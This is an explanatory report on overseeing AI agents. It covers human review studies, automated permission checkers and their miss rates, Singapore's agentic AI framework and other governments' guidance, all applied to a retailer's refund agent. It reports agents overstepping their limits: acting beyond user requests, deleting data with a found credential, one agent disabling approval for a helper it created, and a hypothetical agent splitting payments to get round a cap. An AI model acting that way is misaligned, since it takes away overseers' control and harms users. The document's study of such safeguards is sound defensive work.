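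The rarity of bad requests may also explain much of the difference between studies. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day of emails, travel and shopping. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a lounge pass or reading private messages.

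| Study | Bad requests each person saw | Share of bad requests stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, coding prompts | 1 in a session, sometimes after 50 others | 13.6% |
| Yan, approving every action | 7 of 18 | 59.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues, conventional prompt | 6 of 12 | 45.0% |
| Hossain and colleagues, most informative prompt | 6 of 12 | 75.8% |

The tasks and the people also differed, so rarity can't be the full explanation. But perhaps one in 100 or 1,000 of the retailer's refunds is wrong, which looks more like the first row than the others.

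Yan also tested an automated reviewer that referred 10 of the 18 actions to the user, including all seven that went too far. Users still approved those seven 46% of the time. A third group wrote standing rules in advance but chose "ask me" for 81% of them, so they still made most of the decisions themselves. This group stopped only about 40% of the actions that went too far. Participants in all three groups reported a similarly high sense of control.

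People's confidence is a poor guide to how well they have checked something. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 people review agent-written code that passed the visible tests but sometimes contained a hidden defect. Reviewers missed the defect in 43 of 71 tasks, and in 34 of those 43 they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Review time was a better guide, averaging 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it.

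A visible failure made people more alert, but perhaps not for long. They caught 12 of 24 hidden defects in the task immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The samples are small, but the results fit the decline that Anthropic observed.

Sending more actions to a person for review can make a system less safe if the person's attention runs out. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who makes no mistakes for the first 25 reviews and then gets steadily worse. Given 125 difficult actions, the system let 57% of the dangerous ones through when it sent everything to the reviewer, and 42% when it sent only the riskiest 64%. The result follows directly from the assumed fatigue, so the retailer can't use it to estimate how many reviews a real clerk can handle.

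### How an automated checker decides

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an earlier version of the checker. Routine actions, such as reading a file, go ahead without review. For riskier ones, a second model reads the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so a persuasive but mistaken explanation can't affect its decision.

The checker model first makes a quick decision to allow or block the action, with instructions to block when in doubt. If it decides to block, it looks again and reasons through what the command would do and whether the user authorised it. For example, when a user said "cancel my job", an agent searched a shared computing cluster and tried to delete the job with the most similar name. The checker should block this because the job might belong to somebody else.

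After a block, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. It has to stop and ask a person after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. Most false alarms therefore lead to a retry and don't interrupt anybody.

The second look greatly reduces false alarms but lets more dangerous actions through. Anthropic tested the checker on 10,000 ordinary tool calls by its employees and on 52 real cases in which Claude had overstepped:

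| | Ordinary calls blocked | Overeager actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Quick decision only | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Quick decision, then a second look | 0.4% | 17% |

With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 8% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the checker had detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. Anthropic says that auto mode is no substitute for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure, and it repeated that advice in August. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), an independent test on deliberately ambiguous tasks, found a much higher miss rate, 81.0%.

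An automated check can be worthwhile even if it misses that much, because it costs so little. Suppose it costs one cent per refund and catches 19% of errors. On a $40 refund with a 1% chance of error, it prevents an average loss of nearly eight cents. If it also blocks 0.4% of correct refunds and resolving each one takes $1 of a clerk's time, that adds less than half a cent to the average cost. Paying a person $1 to review each refund would cost more than the 40 cents it could save on average, even if they caught every error.

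The retailer can't assume that a checker for coding agents would work on refunds, though. Auto mode mainly judges whether an action is destructive or unauthorised, and a model that can't see the order can't distinguish a $400 refund on a $40 claim from any other payment. A fixed rule that rejects refunds above the purchase price would catch that mistake. A checking model is more useful for judgements such as whether a photo matches the customer's description of the damage. It should preferably be a different model from the agent's, so that the two are less likely to make the same mistakes.

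### Cursor and Codex

Cursor, the coding tool from the PocketOS incident, now has an automated checker called Auto-review. Gomes and McPeak explain in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that it uses a small, fast model that can open files before deciding. Reading a script before allowing a command to run it is worth the time, because the command may be harmless or disastrous depending on what the script contains.

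Cursor's developers tested the automated checker on 6,122 labelled examples from about 12 hours of their own work, plus invented cases such as an agent reading secrets or touching live data. They also ran the same cases repeatedly. If the checker allowed a case six times and blocked it four times, they took this as a sign that the checker's instructions were unclear.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes how an automated checker in OpenAI's Codex handles a typical 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. The sandbox contained 9,280 of them, so they needed no approval. The other 720 would each have interrupted a person under manual approval. The checker reviewed them instead and refused seven. The agent found a safer route in four of those cases and stopped to ask the user in the other three.

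| | Actions blocked | Dangerous actions caught |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (earlier version) | 0.4% of ordinary calls | 83% of 52 real overeager actions |
| Codex | 1% of reviewed actions | 90.3% of invented overeager actions |
| Cursor | About 4% of reviewed actions | No published figure |

These figures can't be used to rank the three products, because each company tested its own checker on its own cases. Cursor's 4% includes correct blocks and covers only actions that the sandbox and the list of permitted commands had not already settled. Gomes and McPeak add that about 7% of chats in this mode are interrupted at least once. That is good evidence that the mode is convenient, but without a miss rate a customer can't work out how much harm the checker prevents.

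The Codex figures also show that the sandbox reduced the number of actions OpenAI's checker had to judge from 10,000 to 720. Trębacz and colleagues still warn that the checker does not guarantee security, and that testers sometimes misled it.

### Reviewing fewer, larger decisions

People may review an agent's actions better when they have fewer decisions to make and each one matters more. According to Anthropic, Claude Code users reject 39% of the agent's proposed plans, compared with 3% of its requests to run individual commands. They are evidently reading the plans. But users may reject a plan because it is slow or they prefer another approach, so the 39% doesn't show how many dangerous plans they catch.

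Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly in *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, which compared four ways of supervising an agent on live websites, with 48 participants. Agents took fewer problematic actions under plan-based supervision. But once a problematic action was visible, people using plans were not correspondingly better at stopping it. Reviewing plans therefore seems to work mainly by preventing problematic actions.

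A plan also leaves out details. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* notes that somebody who approves a high-level plan can't catch a wrong value in a later command. A reviewer could reasonably approve "Refund the customers whose plates arrived broken", and the agent could still pay one of them $400 for a $40 plate. Agents can also depart from their plans. The PocketOS agent made its deletion in response to a problem it met during the task, so a sensible plan approved beforehand would not have mentioned the deletion.

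Checks partway through a task can catch some of these departures. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) presents a model that places checks where they minimise the expected total time. Checking every step is tedious, but a user who checks only at the end may have to find an error, correct it and redo everything after it. In a trial with 48 people, tasks with intermediate checks took 13.54% less time than tasks with a single check at the end, and 39 participants preferred the intermediate checks.

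That model assumes that the agent can redo the work, which isn't true of a payment or an email. A timetable designed to save time could easily put a check just after an irreversible step. The retailer should place a check immediately before any irreversible step that is worth reviewing, and use the model to schedule the other checks.

For refunds, the retailer could combine the two approaches by holding payments for an hour and releasing them in batches. A manager would then make 24 decisions a day instead of 2,000. Each batch would show the number of refunds, their total value, the number of late claims, and the few payments that looked most unusual. If the agent misread the returns window, about eight late claims would appear in every batch, which would be much easier to notice than one late claim among a day's individual prompts. A single plausible mistake would still go unnoticed in a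 batch, and someone would have to approve batches overnight.

The manager should also be able to correct a payment, not just approve or reject it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) gives the example of Amazon's Bedrock Agents, which lets a person either confirm an action or change its details before it goes ahead.

### Checking the reviewers

To apply the cost rule, the retailer needs to know what share of errors its reviewers catch. It could start by measuring the override rate, which is how often reviewers disagree with the agent. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, suggest tracking whether this rate falls over time or as the work becomes more complex. They argue that supervising automation erodes the attention and skill that supervision requires, so a good reviewer may become less effective within months.

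An override rate is ambiguous by itself. If clerks rejected 3% of the agent's refunds in January and 1% in June, either the agent improved or the clerks stopped checking carefully. Review times can help tell these apart. If clerks spend less and less time on each refund, or no longer spend longer on complicated ones, they are probably paying less attention.

Planting known errors gives a more direct answer. The retailer could slip 20 wrong refunds a month into the clerks' queue, with the payment system set to block them whatever the clerks decide. If the clerks catch 17, their catch rate is about 85%, though with so few cases it could plausibly be from 62% to 97%. The planted errors should be rare and look like real ones, since clerks who expect a trap in every batch will be unusually careful. The retailer can also run the same refunds through its automated checker to compare it with the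 clerks, as Anthropic did.

If the catch rate drops, Mitchell and colleagues recommend breaks, rotation between tasks, or retraining. They also suggest that reviewers regularly do the underlying work without AI, so that they still know what a correct decision looks like. They advise against assigning reviews to anyone who benefits from quick approval. For example, a clerk with a target of 60 refunds an hour has a strong reason to approve them quickly.

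Mitchell and colleagues warn that monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that people may start working to score well on the measure. If the retailer penalises clerks for missing planted errors, their safest course is to refuse every doubtful claim. The retailer would therefore also need to count the honest customers they turn away.

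## How does Singapore's framework tie controls to the risk of a use case?

The retailer needs a method for deciding which kinds of refund to control with limits, clerks or automated checkers. Singapore's government launched such a method, the Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, on 22 January 2026. IMDA, the agency that wrote the framework, released version 1.5 on 20 May after hearing from more than 60 companies, and updated that version on 5 June.

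The framework is for any organisation that deploys agents, whether it builds or buys them. It is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, as Bird & Bird lawyers explain in Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*. The framework covers assessing and limiting risks in advance, keeping people accountable, using technical controls, and helping users act responsibly.

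### Does the job need an agent?

Under IMDA's method, an organisation should first decide whether the job suits an agent by weighing the risks against the benefits. Some jobs are better done by a conventional program that follows fixed steps.

Suppose that for 1,200 of the retailer's 2,000 daily requests, the item has reached the warehouse within the returns window. A conventional program can pay these by checking the order and comparing two dates. The agent would handle only the other 800, such as claims about cracked plates. If a fault made the agent pay $500 on every request for six hours, the retailer could lose $100,000 instead of $250,000. The conventional program could have faults too, but its rule is much easier to test.

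### Weighing impact and likelihood

If the job suits an agent, the organisation considers five factors that affect the impact of a failure and five that affect its likelihood. The last column applies them to the refund agent.

| Affects | Factor | What raises the risk | Refund agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impact | Type of work | Errors are hard to tolerate, or important processes depend on the agent | Payments must be accurate, but staff could take over |
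| Impact | Sensitive data | The agent can see personal or confidential data, especially if it remembers the data between sessions | Reads customers' records |
| Impact | Access to outside systems | The agent can leak data to them or overload them | Emails customers and sends payments |
| Impact | Scope of actions | The agent can change things, or has many actions to choose from | Has a few tools, but two of them change things |
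| Impact | Reversibility | Changes are hard to undo or create obligations, such as a contract | Can't recall emails, and may not recover payments |
| Likelihood | Autonomy | The agent chooses its own steps | Settles claims without approval |
| Likelihood | Task complexity | The task has many steps or needs careful analysis | Short task, but some claims need judgement |
| Likelihood | Exposure to outside systems | Untrusted material can reach the agent | Reads messages from anyone who files a claim |
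| Likelihood | Outside supplier | The organisation has little view of the agent's workings, or control over them | Depends on who built it |
| Likelihood | System complexity | Several agents interact | Works alone |

Outside systems appear under both headings because an agent that can reach them can do more damage and is also more likely to read something that misleads it.

The factors don't include how many actions the agent takes or how soon anybody would notice a mistake, so an agent that pays 20 refunds a day would look the same in this table as one that pays 2,000. IMDA discusses speed and volume elsewhere in the framework and describes its list as non-exhaustive, so the retailer can add both factors itself. It should do so because they determine most of what a repeated error would cost.

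An agent with access to sensitive data can share more of it than necessary even when it does its task competently. Google and several Singapore agencies tested an agent that helped people apply for social assistance. In a significant number of cases, it included personal details that the application did not need. In its logged reasoning, it sometimes judged the details relevant or assumed it had to pass on everything it had received.

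### Setting limits

The next step is to restrict the agent's tools, its freedom to choose its own steps, and the damage it can do if it malfunctions. Where the surrounding system can't enforce a limit, IMDA advises adding monitoring or human review.

IMDA also wants each agent to have its own identity, linked to a person or department responsible for it. As a rule of thumb, people should not be able to give an agent more authority than they have themselves. For example, a clerk who may refund up to $200 could not set up an agent that refunds $500. IMDA acknowledges that existing access systems do not work well when one agent works for several people with different permissions, or creates other agents to help it.

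### Placing approval checkpoints

IMDA recommends human approval for high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions and unusual behaviour, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median. Users can also set their own approval thresholds, for example for large purchases.

The framework's examples of irreversible actions include making payments and sending communications, which are the refund agent's two main jobs. If the retailer followed this advice literally, clerks would have to approve 2,000 payments and 2,000 emails a day, which would take about 67 hours at a minute each. IMDA probably doesn't intend this, since it accepts that continuous oversight becomes impractical at scale. It also describes an agent that needs approval only for payments above a set amount, though the retailer would still have to choose that amount.

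IMDA suggests that reviewers write a justification before approving or rejecting a high-risk action. If no reviewer is available, the system should refuse the action by default. A customer who files a $450 claim at 3 a.m. might then have to wait until morning.

Tencent's coding agent, CodeBuddy, asks for approval depending on the type of action. It reads files freely but asks before it edits a file, runs a command or contacts a website. It also explains complicated commands and their side effects in plain language, which should make people less likely to approve a deletion because the prompt was uninformative. Approval to edit files lasts for one session, but approval to run a command is permanent for that command or project. This seems the wrong way round, because a command can delete far more than most edits can. CodeBuddy partly compensates by asking again when a command looks suspicious,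 even if the user has already approved that type of command.

### Accepting what remains

The organisation then decides whether the residual risk is tolerable, as IMDA doesn't set an acceptable level. With a $5,000 hourly cap and an automatic stop after two hours, a runaway fault would cost the retailer about $10,000 at most, well within its $100,000 ceiling.

The cap does not stop the agent from emailing a customer's home address to an inbox that the customer's violent former partner still reads. The retailer has to consider that risk separately. It could leave home addresses out of the agent's emails, remove the email tool, or accept the remaining chance of a leak. IMDA suggests that senior leaders define an agent's permitted uses and limits on its data access, so this choice should not be left to whoever configures the email tool.

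The organisation has to repeat the assessment when the agent changes. IMDA suggests a full review for a new model or greater autonomy, and a lighter one for minor changes such as prompt refinements. A lighter review of prompt changes could be a mistake, since Claude Code overstepped far more often after Qu and colleagues removed one passage from a prompt. The retailer should rerun its tests after any change to the agent's instructions about refunds or customer data.

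### Dayos: sorting requests

Dayos, an automation company, used its own agent to replace the ServiceNow system that handled its internal IT requests. Before launch, Dayos scored every type of request on severity, reversibility and the feasibility of human review, and used the scores to assign each type to one of three tiers.

| Tier | Share of requests | Severity and reversibility | Examples | Who acts |
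|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | Low severity, fully reversible | Password resets, access requests, status enquiries | The agent, with the requester confirming |
| 2 | 30% | Moderate severity, partially reversible | Accounting updates, failed connections between systems | The agent proposes a fix, and an engineer approves it |
| 3 | 10% | High severity, limited reversibility | Live software releases, security changes, permission changes | People only |

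The tier also determines how the agent works. In Tier 1, the agent proposes a solution and revises it until the requester is satisfied. In Tier 2, it searches logs and connected systems for the probable cause, then writes a diagnosis for the engineer. A reviewer uses the agent's record of its reasoning to audit a sample of Tier 1 requests biweekly.

Dayos reasons that errors in Tier 1 can do no lasting damage because every action there is reversible. This is convincing for a status enquiry but less so for an access request. If the agent gives the wrong person access to a confidential folder, that person will still know what they read after the access is withdrawn. The requester also has little reason to object to getting too much access, so the error could last until an audit finds it. If "biweekly" means every two weeks, that could take two weeks, or longer if the audit's sample misses it.

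Dayos does not let the agent handle "permission modifications". The safety of its tiers therefore depends a good deal on how it distinguishes granting access from modifying permissions, which the case study does not explain.

The percentages are shares of requests, so they don't show where the risk lies. The 10% of requests that people handle could easily account for most of the harm an agent might do, because a bad software release can stop a whole business. Dayos reports that it retired the old system in 45 days and saves $121,000 a year in licence fees, but it doesn't report how many requests the agent got wrong.

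### MSD: sorting agents

The drug company MSD (Merck in the US and Canada), which has 75,000 employees, sorts whole agents instead of individual requests into five levels of agency. The level depends on factors such as the agent's permissions, the human oversight it gets and the data it can use. Agents at the lower levels get a quick, light review. Those at the middle levels go through MSD's established AI impact assessment. Those at the higher levels go to the company's enterprise architects, with testing where appropriate.

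MSD doesn't consider monitoring sufficient for the highest levels, so it is building a system that enforces policy while agents run. It plans to finish this system before enabling those levels.

This leaves reviewers more time for the agents most able to act, but the harm an agent could cause doesn't depend only on its agency. MSD uses agents to help produce protocols for clinical trials. An agent that only drafts protocols has little agency, yet a mistake could affect patients if the human reviewers missed it. A light review of such an agent would be unwise unless the reviewers also considered what the draft was for.

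MSD treats agents inside bought software differently, confining them by default to their vendor's own platform. A vendor has usually tested its agent on that platform, but may not have tested it across several companies' systems. The restriction limits which systems an agent can reach even when MSD can't inspect how the agent works.

The retailer would probably do better with Dayos's approach than MSD's. Its one agent looks up orders, pays refunds and sends emails that may contain personal data. A single rating for the whole agent would be too strict for the lookups or too lax for the emails.

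### OCBC: agents draft and people decide

Bank of Singapore, a private bank owned by OCBC, uses agents to help write source-of-wealth memos, which explain where a client's money came from. The agents extract information from tax filings, company reports, property papers and dividend statements, then draft the memo and check it against internal guidelines. They start only when a predefined workflow triggers them, and they can't accept a client or approve a loan.

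People review the agents' assessment of the financial documents, and later give the memo final approval. The first review helps because someone who sees only the finished memo may not notice that it leaves out a property or gets a dividend wrong. OCBC doesn't say how often reviewers correct the drafts, so it is hard to know how much protection the reviews provide.

A person who makes the final decision doesn't always control the result. The recruitment software company X0PA leaves shortlisting and final selection to people, but its agents score and rank the candidates. A recruiter who reads only the top of the ranking will miss a good candidate near the bottom. X0PA trains recruiters to recognise cases its agents may misjudge, such as unusual career paths, but this helps only if recruiters look far enough down the list to see those cases.

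### OpenClaw: an assistant with too much access

IMDA's *Case Study* (2026) applies the framework to OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that people instruct through chat apps such as WhatsApp and Slack. By default, OpenClaw has the same access as the account that installed it, so it can open any file its user can, including files containing credentials. In a shared Slack channel, it may accept instructions from anyone present. By late April 2026, a public database listed more than 400 security flaws related to OpenClaw, including over 100 high-severity and over ten critical flaws.

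IMDA advises against using the open-source version where errors could have serious consequences, such as in live business systems. For other uses, it recommends letting the agent handle low-risk jobs alone and requiring approval for payments, running code in live systems, deleting critical data, and sending messages on the organisation's behalf. Personal experiments, internal business tools and public-facing services need different levels of protection.

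Some of the advice is more specific than anything in the main framework. An organisation should keep the agent's stop switch, logs and rules for outside connections in a separate system that the agent can't change. It should also move the logs out of OpenClaw's default folder, which the computer clears whenever it restarts. Otherwise, restarting the computer to stop a malfunctioning agent could erase the evidence of what the agent did.

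IMDA also recommends keeping real credentials away from the agent. The agent sends its request with a placeholder, which a separate service replaces with a short-lived credential. If PocketOS had kept all its tokens in such a service, its agent would not have found one in an unrelated file. The service would still need to restrict what each request could do, because otherwise it would supply real credentials for wrong commands too.

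To check the approval step, IMDA suggests asking OpenClaw to clean up a folder. OpenClaw should show which files it would delete and wait for approval. The tester should then refuse permission and see what OpenClaw does.

IMDA prefers several agents with narrow roles to one that can do everything. Narrow roles limit the damage any one agent can do, but they also make the agents less helpful. For example, an assistant with access only to the calendar can't read an email that cancels a meeting. IMDA accepts that users have to trade safety against helpfulness, and asks them to do so deliberately instead of leaving the default settings in place.

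### From capabilities to controls

IMDA's factors help an organisation judge how risky a use case is, but they don't match particular risks to particular controls. IMDA refers readers to GovTech (the government technology agency) and the Cyber Security Agency for fuller lists of controls.

GovTech's Agentic Risk and Capability Framework is also called ARC, but has no connection with the TrustX scheme of the same name. Khoo, Foo and Lee (2025), in *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities*, trace an agent's risks to its components, its design and its capabilities, such as running code, using the internet or modifying files. They then link each source to specific risks and to technical controls for those risks. Applied to the retailer, the part about capabilities might look like this:

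| Capability | What could go wrong | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Read customers' records | The agent opens records it doesn't need | Access only to the record attached to the request |
| Pay refunds | It misreads the amount | The payment system rejects refunds above the purchase price |
| Send emails | It writes to the wrong person | The address must match the one on the record |

Starting from capabilities saves work when an organisation has many agents. If the retailer adds an agent that answers delivery questions by email, it can reuse the last row. But a list like this can miss harms that need two capabilities at once. For example, a leak of personal data requires the agent both to read a record and to send an email, which are in separate rows. The retailer also still needs IMDA's factors to decide how strict a control should be, because an agent that pays $40 refunds and one that pays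 million-dollar invoices have the same capability.

The Cyber Security Agency's draft addendum on securing agentic AI deals mainly with attackers. IMDA recommends it for threat modelling, which is working out the specific steps an attacker might take, and for taint tracing, which is mapping every route by which untrusted data can move through a system.

At the retailer, the untrusted data includes whatever customers write. The refund agent summarises a customer's message in a case note, and a purchasing agent reads the note when deciding what to reorder. An instruction hidden in the message could therefore reach the purchasing agent, which never deals with customers. The retailer could prevent this by having the refund agent choose a reason from a fixed list instead of writing freely. IMDA recommends structured messages between agents for this purpose.

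The same map is useful when nobody is attacking, because a mistake can follow the same route as an attack. A fixed list of reasons helps less against mistakes, since the refund agent could still choose the wrong one. IMDA still called the addendum a draft in the June update to its framework.

### What the Monetary Authority expects of banks

Banks have a regulator that can follow up on its advice, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), which is also the central bank. MAS issued its Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management on 7 October 2026. The guidelines are final but have not taken effect. They apply to all financial institutions and all forms of AI, including agents.

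Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* gives 7 October 2027 as the start date for the requirements on oversight and risk management systems. The requirements for controls across an AI system's life cycle, and for the skills and resources to manage AI, start a year later. A bank deploying agents now therefore has nearly two years before MAS expects the life cycle controls to be in place.

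Financial institutions must apply Singapore's AI risk-management guidelines in proportion to risk, according to Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026). They must also identify and manage AI risks throughout a system's life and manage the risks of AI from other companies. Boards and senior managers must set a clear risk appetite and make clear who is accountable, according to Tan's *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector* (2026).

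The draft that MAS published in November 2025 gives more detail on matching controls to risk. Under the draft, institutions would assess each use of AI by its impact, its complexity and how much they relied on it, then set their controls accordingly, Fintech News Singapore reported. The final guidelines cover the same broad areas that Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS consults on proposed Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* (2025) listed for the draft, though the details may have changed.

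MAS plans to ask the industry in 2027 what further guidance it needs on agents. It has worked with banks and financial technology firms on a white paper about controls that operate while an agent is running. Xinhua's *Singapore unveils safeguards framework for AI agents in finance* (2026) describes checkpoints that verify and record each action before it happens, to keep the agent within its mandate and risk limits. Firms have tested these checkpoints in payments, wealth management and compliance reviews. The retailer's payment system would work similarly if it checked each refund against the original purchase and the hourly cap.

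Banks also have to deal with their customers' agents. In November 2026, MAS's chief, Chia Der Jiun, warned people not to give agents the login details for their financial accounts. MAS plans a common "know your agent" protocol for banks and customers' agents to exchange trusted information, including an agent's identity and authority (Goh, 2026, *Don’t give AI agents your financial accounts login details*). An agent that logs in with its owner's password looks like the owner, so the bank can't easily give it a lower payment limit. If the bank does detect a program, it may block a legitimate user, as apparently happened to owners of the Doubao phone.

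### Factors without thresholds

IMDA's framework lists the factors to consider but doesn't weight them or set the level at which an agent needs stricter controls. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) contrasts it with the EU AI Act, which sorts uses of AI into levels of risk. IMDA instead lists kinds of bad outcome, such as unauthorised actions and data breaches.

Two careful firms can therefore reach different answers. Under Dayos's tiers, a $40 refund fits Tier 1 in severity, but it isn't fully reversible because a customer may not return a mistaken payment. One retailer might put these refunds in Tier 1 and let the agent pay them, while another might put them in Tier 2 and need 33 hours of clerks' time a day to approve them. Both could fairly claim to have followed the framework. A firm under pressure to cut costs has a reason to prefer Tier 1, since it needs no clerks to approve the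 refunds.

There are still fairly strong reasons to leave the thresholds open. A $250,000 loss might close a small shop but would hardly affect a large bank, so no single dollar limit suits both. Error rates also change quickly. For example, unauthorised transactions dropped sharply between two of OpenAI's models. Fixed weights might not help either, because multiplying ratings can rank risks wrongly while making the result look precise.

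Singapore's officials make a similar argument. The digital ministry (MDDI) says in *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) that it wants guardrails that leave space for innovation. According to Fintech News Singapore, MAS chairman Gan Kim Yong defends broad principles as a way for firms to manage risk proportionately while AI evolves. Tan reports "strong support" for this approach among respondents to MAS's consultation, though many were presumably firms that would have to comply. Flexible guidance is also easier to update, and IMDA published version 1.5 of the framework less than four months after the original.

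These are good arguments against giving every firm the same numbers, but not against asking each firm to choose its own in advance. Before it assesses the agent, the retailer could write down that any payment above $100 needs approval and that no single fault may cost more than $100,000. It would then be harder to adjust the tiers to get a convenient answer. An auditor could also see where two firms disagreed and ask them why.

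The company cases are not enough to show whether the method reduces harm, because they are the companies' own accounts. IMDA invites organisations to submit them as practical examples of responsible deployment, so a company whose agent had caused serious harm would be unlikely to submit one. The companies mostly report efficiency results. Cyber Sierra, for example, says its agent cut the time to complete a security questionnaire from more than 100 hours to 15 minutes, but gives no error rate for the answers.

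The framework's cases don't always follow its advice. Stability Solutions, a data verification company, gives its 26 internal agents access to as much company information as possible so that they can coordinate between teams, which is hard to reconcile with least privilege. The company is much stricter with its one public-facing agent, which gets only selected information, and an employee checks outsiders' messages before the agent receives them. However, the internal agents select that information, so a poor choice by one of them could still expose a secret.

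Singapore may move beyond voluntary guidance. In October 2026, Teo said the government was studying stronger safeguards for high-risk uses as AI systems become more autonomous, according to CNA's *Singapore studying stronger safeguards for high-risk AI uses* (2026). To make such safeguards binding, the government would have to define which uses are high-risk, which IMDA's framework currently leaves to each organisation.

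## What do other governments ask for, and where do they disagree?

The European Union has written a list of high-risk uses of AI into law. Cyber security agencies in Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom have instead advised organisations to keep agents away from risky work, at least for now. The refund agent, for example, would probably not count as high-risk under EU law, but the agencies might well advise the retailer not to use it as it stands.

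### Five countries: low-risk work only

The agencies released *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* on 1 May 2026, according to CISA (2026), the US agency that helped write it. The guidance is for governments, operators of critical infrastructure and businesses, and it has no legal force.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners say organisations should use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks" and never give them broad or unrestricted access. They also suggest considering alternatives to agents for repetitive tasks, including dropping the process if it has little value.

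The agencies don't define low risk. They do recommend classifying an agent's actions by potential impact, likelihood and reversibility, then choosing safeguards to match. Approvals get stricter as the stakes rise. For a moderate-stakes action, several agents have to agree. For a high-stakes action, several agents have to agree and a person has to approve as well. The retailer would have to decide where each grade begins, perhaps like this:

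| Action | Stakes | Who must approve |
|---|---|---|
| Open the record attached to a request | Low | Nobody |
| Pay up to $100 | Low | Nobody |
| Pay $100 to $500 | Moderate | Two checking agents |
| Send an email containing personal details | High, because nobody can take it back | Two checking agents and a clerk |

Two approving agents that share a model may well miss the same wrong refunds. The agencies don't require the agents to use different models, so the retailer should add that condition. The clerk in the last row also has to keep reading carefully after two agents have approved.

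The agencies want a system's designers or operators, not the agent, to decide when an action needs approval. An agent that makes this decision can remove the check, as OpenAI's Astra did when it set up an hourly helper and turned off approval for the helper's individual actions. Singapore's framework also lets users set some thresholds. That suits a personal assistant, but at the retailer a hurried clerk could raise the approval threshold from $100 to $500.

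The agencies say an organisation should widen an agent's access and autonomy in stages, using continuous evaluation to decide when to expand or reduce them. They don't set a pass mark for the evaluation. The retailer might raise the payment limit from $100 to $500 after 3,000 refunds without a serious error, and lower it again if the agent splits a payment to get round the limit.

In one of the agencies' scenarios, a company connects another firm's scheduling tool to its customer support agent without properly reviewing the tool's access, and an attacker takes over the tool. The agent relies on permission decisions made at startup, so it can still use account functions that should need a fresh check each time. The attacker then moves on to neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds.

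Checking permissions only at start-up is also dangerous without an attacker. If the retailer noticed a fault and cut the payment limit from $500 to $100, a payment tool that read the limit only at start-up would keep allowing payments of up to $500 until someone restarted it.

### Does a blanket limit go too far?

Taken literally, the advice rules out the refund agent, which handles customers' personal data and pays out money. One objection is that strong limits can keep an agent's errors small and recoverable, in which case a blanket restriction would give up the agent's benefits for little extra safety.

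The retailer can test this objection with its own figures. Without the agent, the clerks' 33 hours of work a day would cost about $365,000 a year at $30 an hour. With the agent, an error rate of 1 in 1,000 costs about $29,000 a year, and one late-claims fault costs $56,000 if the retailer finds it in the weekly accounts. The agent therefore saves about $280,000 a year, before the cost of running it. The hourly cap and automatic stop limit the loss from a runaway fault to about $10,000, so 28 of those faults a year would cancel the saving.

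The objection therefore seems right about payments. It is much weaker for emails, because no cap or backup can undo the disclosure of an address to a violent former partner. The customer bears that harm, even though it is the retailer that saves on clerks' time.

The objection also depends on the limits working. Crane thought the PocketOS token could only manage web domains, and would presumably have called the agent's task low-risk. The agencies are cautious partly because limits may not work as expected, and they warn that gaps in current testing methods can make it "nearly impossible" to validate an agent's security reliably.

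The guidance is less absolute than its best-known sentence, in the introduction, which restricts agents to low-risk tasks. Its conclusion advises organisations to begin with such tasks and to plan cautiously until security practices and standards mature. The guidance also covers approvals for high-stakes actions, which would have little purpose if agents were never involved in them.

The agencies don't explain whether an organisation should judge a task's risk before or after adding controls. The refund agent is off limits if the organisation judges the risk before adding them, but might qualify if it does so afterwards. In that case, the advice would come close to Singapore's approach of checking whether the residual risk is tolerable.

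The retailer could reasonably treat "low-risk only" as the default for each action and relax it only for actions whose limits it has tested. The agent could pay refunds once someone had tried and failed to exceed the caps. Clerks would still send any email containing personal details.

### The EU: classification by intended use

The EU AI Act is binding but has no separate category for agents. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* explains that the Act's definitions of AI systems and general-purpose models already cover agents, and describes the Commission's thinking about them as "only preliminary".

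The European Commission's *AI Act* overview sets out the Act's four levels of risk. The Act bans some uses, such as social scoring, and imposes strict duties on high-risk ones. A third group must meet transparency rules, and most other AI faces few or no requirements under the Act.

An AI system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a regulated product, as in robot-assisted surgery, or because its intended use is on a list. The list covers specific uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. Being used in one of these areas does not by itself make a system high-risk. Under essential services, for example, the list includes assessing people's creditworthiness and pricing their life or health insurance, but not settling refunds for damaged goods.

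The refund agent is therefore almost certainly not high-risk, even though it can open 300,000 records. It could become high-risk if the retailer also used it to assess whether customers are creditworthy enough to pay in instalments.

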